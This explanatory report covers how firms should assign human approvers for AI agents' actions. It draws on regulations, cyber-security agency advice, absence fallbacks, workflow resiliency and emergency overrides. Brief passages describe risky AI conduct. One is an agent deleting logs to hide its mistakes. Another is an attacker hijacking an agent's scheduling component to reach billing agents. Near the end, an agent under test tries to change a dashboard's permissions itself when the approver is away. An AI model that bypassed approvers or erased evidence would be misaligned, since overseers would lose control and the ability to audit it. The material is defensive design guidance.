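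Rule 3110 is written for supervisors of people, so it doesn't settle how a firm should supervise software. The natural solution is to put an agent's work under the principal responsible for the part of the business where the agent is used. If a conditional rule determines which of the agent's orders go through, that principal should own the rule.

### Advice from cyber-security agencies

On 1 May, agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to prevent them from taking any high-impact action without a person's prior approval. The approval is partly meant to stop an agent with a low-risk job from moving on to riskier work.

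The agencies' examples of actions that need a checkpoint include resetting systems, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should stay quarantined until a person reviews them, since an agent could otherwise remove the evidence of its own mistakes. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. Pochampally's finding that models ask less often when acting than when judging supports this advice.

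The guidance also warns of a weakness in role-based authorisation, which is that some systems check an agent's permissions only at startup and keep relying on the result. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over the scheduling component of an agent that handles support tickets. Because the agent still relies on its startup check, the attacker can use account functions that should have needed a fresh check for every request, and goes on to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking identity and authorisation for each request.

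The agencies suggest that several AI agents jointly approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. They give no figures for how many errors either arrangement catches. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. The agencies also tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors, but don't specify what the human approver must know or what position she must hold. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to keep human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

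### Which methods could meet each duty

The last column of the table covers a conditional rule that decides individual cases without a reviewer. The entries in that column are interpretations, because no court or regulator has compared the three methods.

| Source | Status in October 2026 | Who must take part | Is a rule enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Competent people with training, authority and support | No, but it can decide single actions if an assigned person can monitor, override and stop the system |
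| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Law, starting in December 2027 | Two competent people, for remote biometric identification | No, unless the exemption applies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding now | Somebody with real influence over the decision | Only under one of the exceptions, usually with a person available afterwards |
| UK rules on automated decisions | Binding now; guidance in draft | Somebody with real influence, or safeguards for the person affected | Often, with the safeguards |
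| FINRA Rule 3110 | Binding now on US brokerage firms | Named, qualified supervisors | No, but it can decide single actions within a system that a named supervisor oversees |
| Cyber-security agencies | Advice | A person, for high-impact actions | Not for high-impact actions |

Role-based authorisation doesn't meet any of these duties by itself, but it helps with all of them. The retailer can use roles to ensure that only a trained credit manager can confirm a refusal, or that two different people verify a face match. In-workflow confirmation fits best where a person must take part in the individual decision, but it meets the duty only if that person has the information and authority to reach a different answer.

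For instalment applications under the GDPR, a rule could let the agent collect the documents and reject incomplete forms, but a refusal on affordability should go to the credit manager with the applicant's income and outgoings. If the manager sees only the agent's score, her position is much like that of the bank in the SCHUFA case. If the retailer instead relies on the contract exception, it needs to show that automation is necessary for the contract, which is harder when a person could review the few applications it receives each day.

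The retailer's refund rule has a similar weakness, because it denies refunds to a new card even when the customer's old account is closed. If she is legally entitled to the money, that refusal might fall under Article 22, so the message announcing it should tell her how to reach an employee who can help.

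## Who should approve each category of action

Laws and regulators let most companies choose their own approvers. Neither the person using the agent nor a single senior manager would be a suitable approver for escalated calls in all seven of the retailer's categories.

### Five tests for an approver

A person's approval is worth little if she has no right to give it, doesn't understand the request, gains from saying yes, has no time to look or can't say no. Each of these failures suggests a test:

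- Authority: she can commit whatever the action affects, such as the refund budget or the customer records.
- Knowledge: she can tell a right request from a wrong one. IMDA's counterexample is a person who has an agent write software but lacks the engineering knowledge to judge the result.
- Independence: where the stakes warrant it, she didn't ask for the action and doesn't benefit from it.
- Time: she can give each request the minutes it needs, on the days when requests arrive.
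- Power to refuse: she can say no without penalty, and the action then doesn't happen.

Approvers need to understand the agent as well as the subject. IMDA describes how X0PA, a recruitment software company, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers, and trains them to recognise cases that its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths.

The tests often conflict. The clerk who asked for the $900 refund has spoken to the customer and seen the photograph, so she knows more about the broken coffee machine than anyone else at the company. But she is also the requester and wants the complaint closed. The finance director has enough authority and no stake in the complaint, but he has never handled a return and might spend only ten seconds on the request.

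The retailer can reduce the conflict by having the clerk supply the facts and the support manager decide. The clerk writes down what the customer told her and attaches the photograph. The manager will still know a little less than the clerk, but that is worth accepting if the requester benefits from approval, if a mistake would harm somebody else, or if nobody could undo it. None of these applies to a developer whose agent edits her own draft code, so a second approver would only slow her down.

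### One approver for everything

A single approver for all categories would be simple to set up. The usual candidates are the user, the agent's builder, a manager, the security team and a committee.

In the case that IMDA describes, Tencent has CodeBuddy's users approve the agent's actions themselves, since they know what they asked for. Approval of a file edit lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command is permanent for a project or a command. Users and organisations can also set a project's default permission level. IMDA's account recommends stricter settings where the agent can reach secrets, sensitive data or live systems.

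This suits an engineer working on her own code. But a permanent approval amounts to a permission, and the person granting it is the one the prompts interrupt. It also seems odd that approval lasts longer for shell commands, which can do almost anything, than for file edits.

CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, which makes up for some gaps in the user's knowledge. In one example, it proposes a database backup, which it describes as a read-only operation that won't modify the original. An engineer could reasonably approve that. But the command saves a copy of the whole database in a backup folder, and whoever is responsible for customers' data would want to know who can open that folder.

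The agent's builder can help an approver investigate a request, but she shouldn't be the one to approve it. She understands how the agent works and may notice a strange call before anyone else, but she usually doesn't know the refund policy or how long the company must keep its records. She also has an interest in the agent looking useful, and any error may be hers.

A manager can refuse a request from her own staff more easily than a colleague could, but her knowledge and authority cover only her own area. If someone in the warehouse asks for a deletion, the warehouse manager may still not be able to judge it.

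A security team is independent and trained to recognise attacks. IMDA suggests that security teams set the basic guardrails and test them with simulated attacks, while senior leaders decide what the company may use agents for. But neither job involves finding out whether a coffee machine arrived broken, so a $900 refund to the original card would look normal to a security engineer even if the customer's claim were false.

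### Committees and outside approval

There is more evidence about committees than about other possible approvers, because many companies require a change advisory board to approve changes to their software. This board is a committee outside the team that wrote the change. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* reports a survey of almost 1,000 people, most of them engineers or managers in technology.

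DORA, a research project at Google Cloud, grouped its survey respondents by how often their teams released changes, how quickly a finished change reached users, how often changes failed and how long recovery took. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group.

Such approval is meant to prevent failures, but DORA found no evidence that it was associated with a lower failure rate. DORA suggested that extra approvals slow teams down, so they release changes less often and in larger batches, which do more damage when something goes wrong. The survey data supported this explanation.

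A survey taken at one time can't establish that the boards caused the poor performance. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so failures may have led to the boards. Companies with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse than smaller ones. DORA attributes this partly to heavy processes, but large companies differ from small ones in many other ways.

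Companies' own records also raise doubts about boards. The FCA, which regulates financial firms in Britain, analysed more than a million technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none that year. Major changes led to incidents 3.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for all changes.

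Neither figure proves that the boards were useless. People from the firms attributed the higher failure rate of major changes to their greater complexity, and a board that approved all of those changes would have been right in about 96% of cases. Still, a board that never refuses anything may be doing little more than scheduling, and the FCA questions how much assurance such boards provide.

The evidence doesn't favour abandoning control over changes. In the FCA's sample, firms with longer-established governance arrangements had more success with their changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that effective change management correlated strongly with keeping services available. Sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, did not correlate with availability or failure rates.

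DORA's current guidance recommends that a teammate review each change, with automated tests to support the review. This keeps the change's author from approving their own work. A teammate will probably understand the implications of a change, which people far from it may not. The FCA is less confident about peer review, which it calls prone to human error.

Later research shows that speed also matters within the team. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023), teams with faster code reviews had 50 per cent higher software delivery performance. AI makes that speed harder to maintain. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports the project's finding that AI increases the amount of work teams deliver, but often reduces stability if their foundations are weak. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), a Japanese article on a DORA report from June, testing and change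 approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster. Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, includes code review among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders need to overcome.

The retailer makes three production changes a day, still few enough for a careful colleague to review each one. The research is also about software, so it is little help in deciding who should approve a refund or a deletion.

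### The retailer's approvers

The table lists who approves the calls that need a person's decision. Most reads, messages and small refunds run under a rule its owner approved in advance. The job titles are examples. Except in the row on production changes, the choice of approver is based on the five tests, not on measurement.

| Category | Approver | Deputy | Who must not approve | Reason for the choice |
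|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record reads, if unusual or in bulk | Customer records manager | Privacy officer | Whoever wants the data | She answers for the data and knows what each job requires |
| External messages in an employee's name | That employee | None; the message waits | Anyone else | Only she can say what she means |
| External messages that make a promise for the retailer | Support manager | Finance officer | The customer, or the clerk handling the case | A promise of money commits the refund budget |
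| Large refunds | Support manager, who holds the refund budget | Finance officer | The customer, or the clerk who asked | She knows the policy and answers for the cost |
| Record deletions | Customer records manager | Privacy officer | Whoever asked, or anyone whose conduct the record documents | She knows how long the company must keep each record |
| Production changes | A second engineer on the website team, plus the website manager if prices or terms change | Another engineer on the team; the head of sales for the website manager | The engineer who set the agent to work | A teammate understands the code, and the website manager answers for the service |
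| Grants of access to order files | Customer records manager | Privacy officer | The person receiving access, her line manager, or the administrator who makes the change | She answers for what the files reveal |
| Changes to the agent | The manager responsible for the affected category, and a security engineer | Each one's own deputy | The agent's builder, or the initiating user | The effects reach both the business and the controls |

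The initiating user should approve a message only when she speaks for herself. A buyer who has the agent write to a courier knows what she wants to say, though her message must still pass the rules on customer data and promises. A customer in a support chat can't make promises for the retailer.

A budget holder with the authority to approve large refunds may refuse deserved ones when the budget is tight, and a support manager whose bonus depends on customer ratings may approve undeserved ones. The retailer could let customers appeal refusals to the finance officer, who could also check a sample of approvals. If the manager asks the agent for a refund, the request should go straight to the finance officer.

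The person responsible for the records should approve deletions. A database administrator can erase an account and perhaps restore it, but she may not know that the company has to keep the order history. Even the customer records manager may not know that finance needs the account for a tax dispute, so the request should show whether any department has asked to keep the record. If the account contains a complaint about a clerk, that clerk can't approve its deletion.

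DORA's evidence weakens the case for having the service owner approve every production change. Most changes need only a second engineer's approval, though some also involve a business decision. If the agent alters the returns form so that customers have 14 days to send goods back instead of 30, a second engineer can confirm that the form works, but only the website manager can decide whether the retailer wants the shorter period.

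Companies often ask line managers to approve access for their staff. A line manager knows that her new colleague has to trace lost parcels, but she may not know that the order files also contain customers' phone numbers and complaints. She should request the access, and the customer records manager should decide. The records manager may offer narrower access, such as to delivery details alone. At five minutes each, four deletions and two grants of access a day would take the records manager about half an hour, plus time for any unusual reads.

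Two people should approve a change that gives the agent more power, and each should answer a different question. If somebody proposes raising the refund limit, the support manager decides whether the retailer can accept refunds of that size without review. The security engineer checks that the change does nothing else and considers how an attacker could exploit the new limit. If both answered the same general question, each might assume the other had checked. IMDA suggests requiring a written justification for decisions on high-risk actions. Here, a sentence from each approver would show whether they had considered their own question.

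A company of five people can't fill all these posts. If the owner also holds the budget and set up the agent, the company may have no employee who can act as an independent reviewer. She could ask an outside accountant to approve large payments, or set the agent's limits low enough that she can afford any mistakes it makes.

### Sponsors answer for the agent

The person accountable for an agent's existence does not have to be the person who approves its actions. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities, separates several kinds of responsibility. An owner manages technical matters such as settings and credentials. A sponsor is accountable for the agent's business purpose, and every agent identity needs at least one sponsor at creation. An agent can also have a manager, who is responsible for it within the company's hierarchy.

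The sponsor decides whether to renew or remove the agent and requests access for it. After a security incident, she may judge whether its behaviour was expected. Microsoft doesn't list approving individual tool calls among her duties, and a company shouldn't give her that duty automatically. The support manager is the natural sponsor for the retailer's agent, but she knows when a refund is deserved, not when the company may erase an account. A sponsor who requests more access for the agent also shouldn't approve that request.

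The default choice of sponsor is another reason to keep the sponsor and approver roles separate. If a user creates an agent without naming a sponsor, Microsoft generally makes that user the sponsor, unless the user administers the system. This ensures that somebody is accountable for the agent, but if sponsors also approved actions, that user would be approving the actions of an agent they had created.

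A sponsor can also disable the agent, but only a resource owner or an administrator can restore it. Microsoft's documentation used to say that sponsors could restore agents too. Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), part of a site that tracks changes to that documentation, recorded the correction in September. The retailer could similarly let any one of the approvers in its table lower a limit or stop the agent immediately, but require two people to raise the limit or restart the agent.

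### The register

The retailer needs a register that its software can use to find the right approver for each request. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that the question "who is responsible for this agent?" needs a quick and reliable answer. So does the question of who can approve a $900 refund. An entry for large refunds might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
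|---|---|
| Requests covered | Refunds that the refund rule escalates |
| Approver's post | Support manager |
| Deputy's post | Finance officer |
| People excluded | The initiating user, the clerk on the case and the agent's builder |
| Question to answer | Does this customer deserve this refund? |
| Person who maintains the entry | Head of operations |
| Next review | 1 March |

The entry gives a post instead of a person's name, because people change jobs more often than companies change who is responsible for refunds. When a request arrives, the software turns the post into a person:

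1. It finds the entry that covers the request.
2. It looks up who holds the post today in the staff directory.
3. If that person is on the excluded list for this request, it uses the deputy's post instead.
4. It sends the request to one person and records her name.
5. When she answers, it checks that she still holds the post.

The log must contain the approver's name as well as their job title. If it contained only "support manager", an investigator a year later would have to work out who held that job when the action was approved.

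Approval requests are better sent to one person than to a whole group, although using a group would be simpler. In a group, each member may assume that another has checked the request, and a clerk may learn which member always says yes. A team can still share the work through a rota, provided that only one person holds the post at any given time. Microsoft lets a group sponsor an agent, which gives every member a sponsor's rights. This works well for stopping an agent, because whoever notices the problem can act.

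The company closes an employee's account when she leaves, but not when she moves to another department. She could go on approving refunds for months after a move unless the directory removes her from her old post the same day. Any request still waiting for her answer should then go to whoever holds the post next.

When an agent's sponsor moves or leaves, Microsoft's automated steps can notify the sponsor's manager and any co-sponsors, or transfer the sponsorship to the manager. A transfer ensures that someone remains accountable for the agent. If the retailer transferred approval rights in the same way, a head of operations who has never judged a large refund could become responsible for approving them. The retailer should instead leave the post vacant and send requests to the deputy until it appoints a qualified successor.

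Somebody also has to keep the register accurate. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* describes finding the right accountable person for each agent as work that may involve many teams and has to continue as the company deploys new agents. Staff should also be able to read the register. In the 2019 survey, DORA found that respondents with a clear process for approving changes were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group. This is also only an association, but publishing the register takes very little work.

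### Blame without control

A named approver could be useful to a company mainly as somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

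One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a pipe that clogged. Elish writes that the operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it.

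After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who may have been looking away from the road. Investigators reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in safety features were off while Uber's software was driving. Elish questions whether the safety driver's role was reasonable, since people are bad at taking over suddenly from a system that usually works.

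An approver who sees hundreds of good requests for every bad one has a similar job. Suppose the retailer's manager approves a fraudulent $900 refund, and the request left out the evidence that would have warned her. The log contains her name and the word "approved". The company could easily discipline her and leave the request screen unchanged.

To meet this objection, the retailer must give the named approver authority, information and time. The manager must be able to refuse the refund and have the agent stopped if its requests are repeatedly wrong. Each request must show her the facts that would reveal a mistake, and the retailer must limit how many she receives. IMDA recommends tracking how quickly approvers respond, since very short times can be a sign of fatigue or too much trust in the agent. If the retailer can't meet these conditions for a category of action, it should block those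 actions or let a rule decide.

This reply is right but incomplete, because an approver with all three will still miss some harmful requests, so the retailer can't fairly treat every miss as misconduct. She should answer for a decision by explaining what she saw and why she agreed. If she risked punishment for every bad approval but never for a bad refusal, she would also start refusing refunds that customers deserve.

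The approver should be responsible only for her own part, as in PwC Singapore's division of responsibility for its report-drafting agent. The retailer can also list in the register who is responsible for the agent's behaviour, the request screen and the approver's workload, so that an investigator has more than one name to start from.

In one of Elish's cases, the Therac-25, the operators escaped blame. This radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. By the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer after months of work. Before telling anyone whose mistake it was, the retailer should therefore establish what the request showed, how many other requests the manager had that day, and who could have changed the request or the workload.

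## When the approver is unavailable

The retailer's register names an approver, and usually a deputy, for each category of action, but either can be asleep, ill or personally involved when a request arrives. The agent's action is then on hold, perhaps with a customer waiting, so the company must decide in advance what the software does next.

### Why nobody has answered

A request for a $900 refund can go without a valid answer for several reasons:

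- Late answer: the support manager is in a meeting and replies two hours later.
- Unplanned absence: she is at home with a fever and hasn't told anyone.
- Planned absence: she is on leave until Monday.
- Conflict of interest: the refund is for a coffee machine she bought herself.
- Vacant post: she has left the company and has no successor yet.

For the first hour or two, the software can't tell whether the manager is in a meeting or ill, so it needs a time limit. In the other three cases, the staff directory and the register already show that the manager can't decide, so the software can send the request to the finance officer immediately. When there is a conflict of interest, the manager may be available to answer within seconds, so the software must also keep the request away from her.

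A late answer from the original approver can override a deputy's decision. Suppose the request moves to the finance officer after two hours and the finance officer refuses it. The manager then comes out of her meeting and approves it. If her copy of the request is still open, the refund goes ahead despite the refusal. The software should therefore cancel the manager's copy when it sends the request to the deputy. Similarly, a manager on holiday shouldn't be able to approve refunds from her phone while somebody else holds her authority.

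### Seven responses

The table shows what each possible response would mean for the $900 refund.

| Response | At the retailer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The request stays open until the manager answers | The customer has no date, and the facts may change |
| Expire and deny | The request lapses after two working days | A deserved refund fails although nobody judged it |
| Pass to a deputy | The finance officer decides | The deputy has less practice with returns |
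| Escalate | The finance director decides | He has more authority but knows less about damage claims |
| Ask a pool | Three people get the request, and the first answer counts | The fastest reader decides, who may not be the most careful |
| Take a smaller, reversible action | The agent reserves a replacement machine | Somebody still has to decide about the refund |
| Use an emergency override | A clerk pays now and explains later | A later review can't bring the money back |

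Most requests need a sequence of these. The software could remind the manager after two working hours, pass the request to the finance officer after four, and let it expire after two working days. The limits should count only working hours, because otherwise a four-hour limit that starts at 6 p.m. on Friday would run out at 10 p.m., when nobody is in the office. Expiry should close the approval request but leave the customer's case open and return it to the support team, so that somebody tells her what happened.

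The smaller action must be one the agent may already take without approval, and it shouldn't be part of the action on hold. If the agent paid $500 immediately and asked the manager about the remaining $400, it would be splitting the refund to stay within its limit.

### Why silence isn't consent

A company could instead tell its approvers that any request they don't answer within a day will go ahead. This avoids delays and may be tolerable for moving an internal meeting, but it is a bad way to handle payments, deletions or anything else that is harmful or hard to reverse.

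An approver's silence is weak evidence about whether a request is good, because people fail to answer good and bad requests for the same reasons. If silence counted as approval and the manager missed 20 per cent of requests, one of the retailer's five large refunds each day would go out unread. In the earlier illustration, 5 per cent of large refunds are wrong and each error costs $800, so the retailer would lose $14,600 a year on about 18 unread wrong refunds.

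The real loss could be higher, because people can choose when to ask. A thief who knows that unanswered claims are approved will file his on the first day of the manager's holiday. He could also send more requests than the manager can review before the deadline. Under the opposite rule, the same tricks would only delay his payment.

When a request goes through by default, nobody has decided to approve it, so nobody can explain afterwards why it went through. For example, the log might contain a manager's name for a refund she never saw.

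Blocking the action, known as failing closed, also has drawbacks. A customer who is owed $900 has to wait for it. But the retailer can pay her the next day with an apology, while it may never recover money sent to a thief. In some cases, doing nothing is more harmful, such as when a website fault is charging customers twice. For these cases, the company should write a conditional rule that permits a particular remedy and have its owner approve it in advance, so that the remedy still rests on a person's decision and not on the lack of a reply.

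### The chance that somebody answers

Deputies and pools of approvers make a timely answer more likely. If each approver answers in time with probability a (say, 80 per cent), independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n approvers answers in time is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance of enough answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.8 | 80% |
| Any one of three | 1 − 0.2³ | 99.2% |
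| Any two of three | (3 × 0.8² × 0.2) + 0.8³ | 89.6% |
| Two particular people, both required | 0.8² | 64% |
| Two particular people, each with a deputy | (1 − 0.2²)² | 92.2% |

With five large refunds a day, a single approver would leave one a day without a timely answer, while a pool of three would leave about one every 25 days. Deputies matter most when two people must approve a request, as with changes to the retailer's agent. Without deputies, more than a third of those requests would stall.

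Absences often aren't independent, because colleagues share public holidays, offices and phone networks. If all three approvers are away together 5 per cent of the time, and each independently answers 80 per cent of requests the rest of the time, the share of requests that nobody answers rises from 0.8 to 5.8 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.992).

Adding a fourth approver from the same office would raise the figure only to 94.8 per cent, and adding more could never raise it above 95 per cent. A fourth approver in another country, who doesn't share the holiday, would raise it to 98.8 per cent. When choosing deputies, the retailer should therefore ask what could keep them and the approver away at the same time.

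### What a larger pool costs

GitHub, a platform for storing and releasing code, lets a company list up to six people or teams as reviewers for a release. Only one of them needs to approve it, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. The company can also stop people from approving releases they started. Reviewers need permission to read the code, but they may not understand it.

The retailer would have the same difficulty if it added people to its pool of approvers for large refunds. Suppose the support manager catches half of all wrong refunds, while two colleagues who rarely see damage claims each catch a fifth. The retailer denies any request that nobody answers.

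| Who decides | Requests answered in time | Wrong refunds approved |
|---|---|---|
| The manager alone | 80% | 40% |
| The manager, with the others as deputies | 99.2% | 55% |
| Whichever of the three answers first | 99.2% | 69% |

The last row assumes that each of the three is equally likely to answer first. The pool and the deputies answer the same number of requests, but the deputies approve fewer wrong refunds because the most knowledgeable person gets the first chance to decide. However, using deputies causes a delay whenever the manager is away without warning.

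A pool also spreads responsibility, and it is a much weaker check if the agent can respond to one member's refusal by asking the next. With the same three people all available, a wrong refund would then be blocked only if all three refused it, which has a 2 per cent chance of happening (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2). One member's refusal must therefore close the request for all of them, and any appeal should go to somebody who can see that refusal.

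### Workflow resiliency

Percentages don't show whether a particular absence would leave the retailer with nobody who may act. *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* (Wang and Li, 2007) proposed a way to check this. Its workflows consist of steps, a list of who may perform each one, and constraints, such as a rule that two steps need different people. A valid plan assigns every step to a permitted person without breaking a constraint. A workflow is resilient if the remaining staff can still carry out a valid plan when up to t people are absent.

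Wang and Li define three forms:

- Static resiliency: t people are absent from the start, and nobody else leaves. The remaining staff must have a valid plan whichever t people are missing. This suits work that takes about fifteen minutes.
- Decremental resiliency: people may leave between steps and don't return, with at most t absences in total. This suits work that takes a day.
- Dynamic resiliency: up to t people may be absent at each step, but they can return while others leave. This suits work with, for example, one step a day.

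They describe the second and third forms as games. Before each step, an opponent removes people, and a planner assigns the step to somebody who remains. The workflow is resilient if the planner can finish it however the opponent plays. Dynamic resiliency is the most demanding form and static resiliency the least.

Suppose three people at the retailer handle large refunds and at most one of them is away (t = 1). The clerk or the support manager can request a refund, and the support manager or the finance officer can approve it, but nobody may approve their own request. The arrangement is statically resilient because any two of the three can request and approve a refund between them.

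| Away throughout | Who requests | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Support manager | Finance officer |
| Support manager | Clerk | Finance officer |
| Finance officer | Clerk | Support manager |

It is also decrementally resilient. If everyone is present at first, the clerk should make the request, which leaves both the manager and the finance officer free to approve it if the other goes home ill. If somebody leaves before the request, nobody else can leave afterwards, so the table applies.

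This depends on choosing the right person for the first step. If the manager makes the request even though the clerk is free, and the finance officer then falls ill, nobody can approve it. Wang and Li assume that the planner considers every later step before each choice, which a busy support team may not do. The retailer's software could recommend that a clerk make the request whenever one is available.

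The arrangement isn't dynamically resilient. On Monday the clerk is away, so the manager makes the request. On Tuesday the clerk is back but the finance officer is away. The manager can't approve her own request and the clerk can't approve any, so the refund is stuck even though only one person was absent each day. The clerk could file the request again under her own name, but the manager would then be approving a refund she had requested herself.

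A second clerk would solve the problem without adding an approver. With only one person away at a time, a clerk could always make the request, leaving the manager and the finance officer free for the next day.

Adding one more constraint can also remove decremental resiliency. Suppose the retailer requires whoever requests a refund to write to the customer once it has gone through. Any two of the three can still handle the whole case if they stay all day. But if the requester goes home after the first step, nobody else may write the message. Wang and Li's example, a university's procedure for grant proposals, has a similar rule that the account manager who reviews a proposal must also submit it.

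### How hard resiliency is to check

Wang and Li showed that deciding whether a workflow has a valid plan is NP-complete, even when everybody is present. A computer can check a proposed plan quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case. Static resiliency also requires a plan for every possible set of absences. Wang and Li proved that checking it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and that it belongs to the class coNP^NP, also written Π₂ᵖ. They left open whether it is among the hardest problems in that class. In *Results in Workflow Resiliency*, Fong (2018) proved that it is.

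Decremental and dynamic resiliency are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit. *The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* (2015) classifies both the same way.

These results concern how the work grows as workflows get larger, so checking can still be practical for a small company. If the retailer had 12 people involved in refunds and wanted to allow for any 2 absences, 66 different pairs could be absent. For each pair, the two steps could be assigned to the remaining ten people in at most 100 ways. A computer would therefore have to check at most 6,600 assignments to test for static resiliency.

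Such a check gives only a yes or no answer. Fong describes other researchers' argument that a company learns more from the degree of resiliency, and he recommends testing a workflow against several definitions with different numbers of absences. The retailer can use the check to find absences that would stop a refund, then estimate from its own records how often they happen.

The theory also assumes that everyone who may perform a step is equally good at it, so the retailer can't use it to judge whether a deputy knows enough. Wang and Li leave delegation, where an absent person hands her authority to someone else, for later work. Delegation could keep work moving, but it can also defeat the separation of duties. For example, a manager who leaves early might hand her approvals to the clerk who made the requests. The retailer can avoid this by appointing deputies in advance and checking them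 against the list of excluded people for each request.

### Emergency override in health care

Hospitals can't always wait for an approver. A doctor may need the record of an unconscious patient she has never treated, and the patient could die if access is refused. Many hospital systems therefore have an emergency override, often called break-glass access after the glass cover on a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* summarises the usual conditions: a clinician may override the normal controls in a true emergency, but she must give a reason, the system logs the access, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

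The system can also immediately alert a responsible person by email, text message or phone (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013, *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*). That person or somebody else can then investigate whether the access was justified. Some designs also limit what the override permits. *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network* describes a design in which an emergency team sets when access starts and ends. Medical staff can read patient data but not change it, except that they get extra time to add details of treatment.

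Overrides meant for exceptional cases can become routine. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides and found the uses "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because it was so large and so many of the stated reasons were standard phrases or uninformative.

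According to *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a study in Norway found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that about 45 per cent of users had done so. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* used a simulation to estimate the auditing work at a large hospital. It found that a complete audit was not feasible and that checking even a few per cent of the entries would be a very large job.

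Most of the accesses may still have been proper, since clinicians may have needed the records for ordinary care that the roles failed to anticipate. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons were a useful starting point for meeting those needs without an override. A company should likewise treat frequent overrides as evidence that a role, a rota or a time limit is wrong.

The practice needs stricter limits when it moves from hospitals to AI agents. The hospital override mostly lets a person see information, whereas an agent's tools can also pay out money and erase records, and a review can't undo either. Urgent cases are also rarer with agents; a customer who waits a day for $900, for example, may be annoyed but isn't in danger.

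At the retailer, only the engineers on call should have an override, and only for faults on the live website. Each override could last an hour, cover one part of the site, and alert the website manager when an engineer uses it. Another engineer would review the change on the next working day. The agent should have no access to the override, because an agent that can declare an emergency can approve its own actions. The retailer makes about 90 production changes a month, so ten overrides in a month would mean one change in nine went live without prior review.

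By default, GitHub administrators can bypass the approval rules for releases, though a company can switch that option off. According to the current edition of GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the administrator selects one or more environments, such as the live website, enters a comment and starts all the jobs waiting there. An administrator with one urgent repair should therefore check what else is in the queue. The company also has to arrange its own review afterwards.

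### Product defaults when nobody answers

GitHub has also let old requests expire. *Reviewing deployments*, in its edition for a version of GitHub's server software discontinued in September 2023, specified that a job would fail automatically if it was not approved within 30 days. The current edition gives no time limit. A 30-day limit prevents a forgotten release from waiting for ever, but it is far too long for a refund. A company that relies on a product's default should check that the default still exists.

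When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. According to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the agent can't make progress and the classifier blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session. In an unattended run there is nobody to ask, so Claude Code ends the run.

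The limit on repeated blocks distinguishes a single classifier mistake from an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. The retailer could apply a similar limit when people refuse requests. If a manager has refused three versions of the same refund, a fourth should go to somebody who can find out why the agent keeps requesting it.

Anthropic's documentation describes unattended runs that start in manual mode rather than auto mode. In these runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied a rule or a program that can approve it. Claude Code also denies a call if it requests a review from a model on Anthropic's server and gets no verdict, for example because the check timed out.

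Denying a call or ending a run is safer than acting without the approver's decision, but it can leave work half finished. If the retailer's agent stops after paying a refund but before telling the customer, she may ask for the money again. The software should give the support team a list of what the agent completed and what it didn't.

### When the owner is away

An agent may try to bypass an approver who is away. One that Vuppala's team was testing did this when it tried to change a dashboard's permissions itself. Vuppala doesn't say in Biometric Update whether the attempt succeeded, but he uses the incident to explain what should happen when an imaginary employee, Emily, makes the same request.

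Emily asks for access to the dashboard, then says its owner is out today and asks the agent to let her in. The agent calls the permission endpoint, where the application accepts changes to who can see what. The application refuses because the caller is the assistant, not an administrator. The agent tells Emily that it can't grant access and that her request is awaiting approval. If company policy names a backup approver, the agent offers to ask that person. The refused call goes into a log that the agent can't edit, with a link to her original request.

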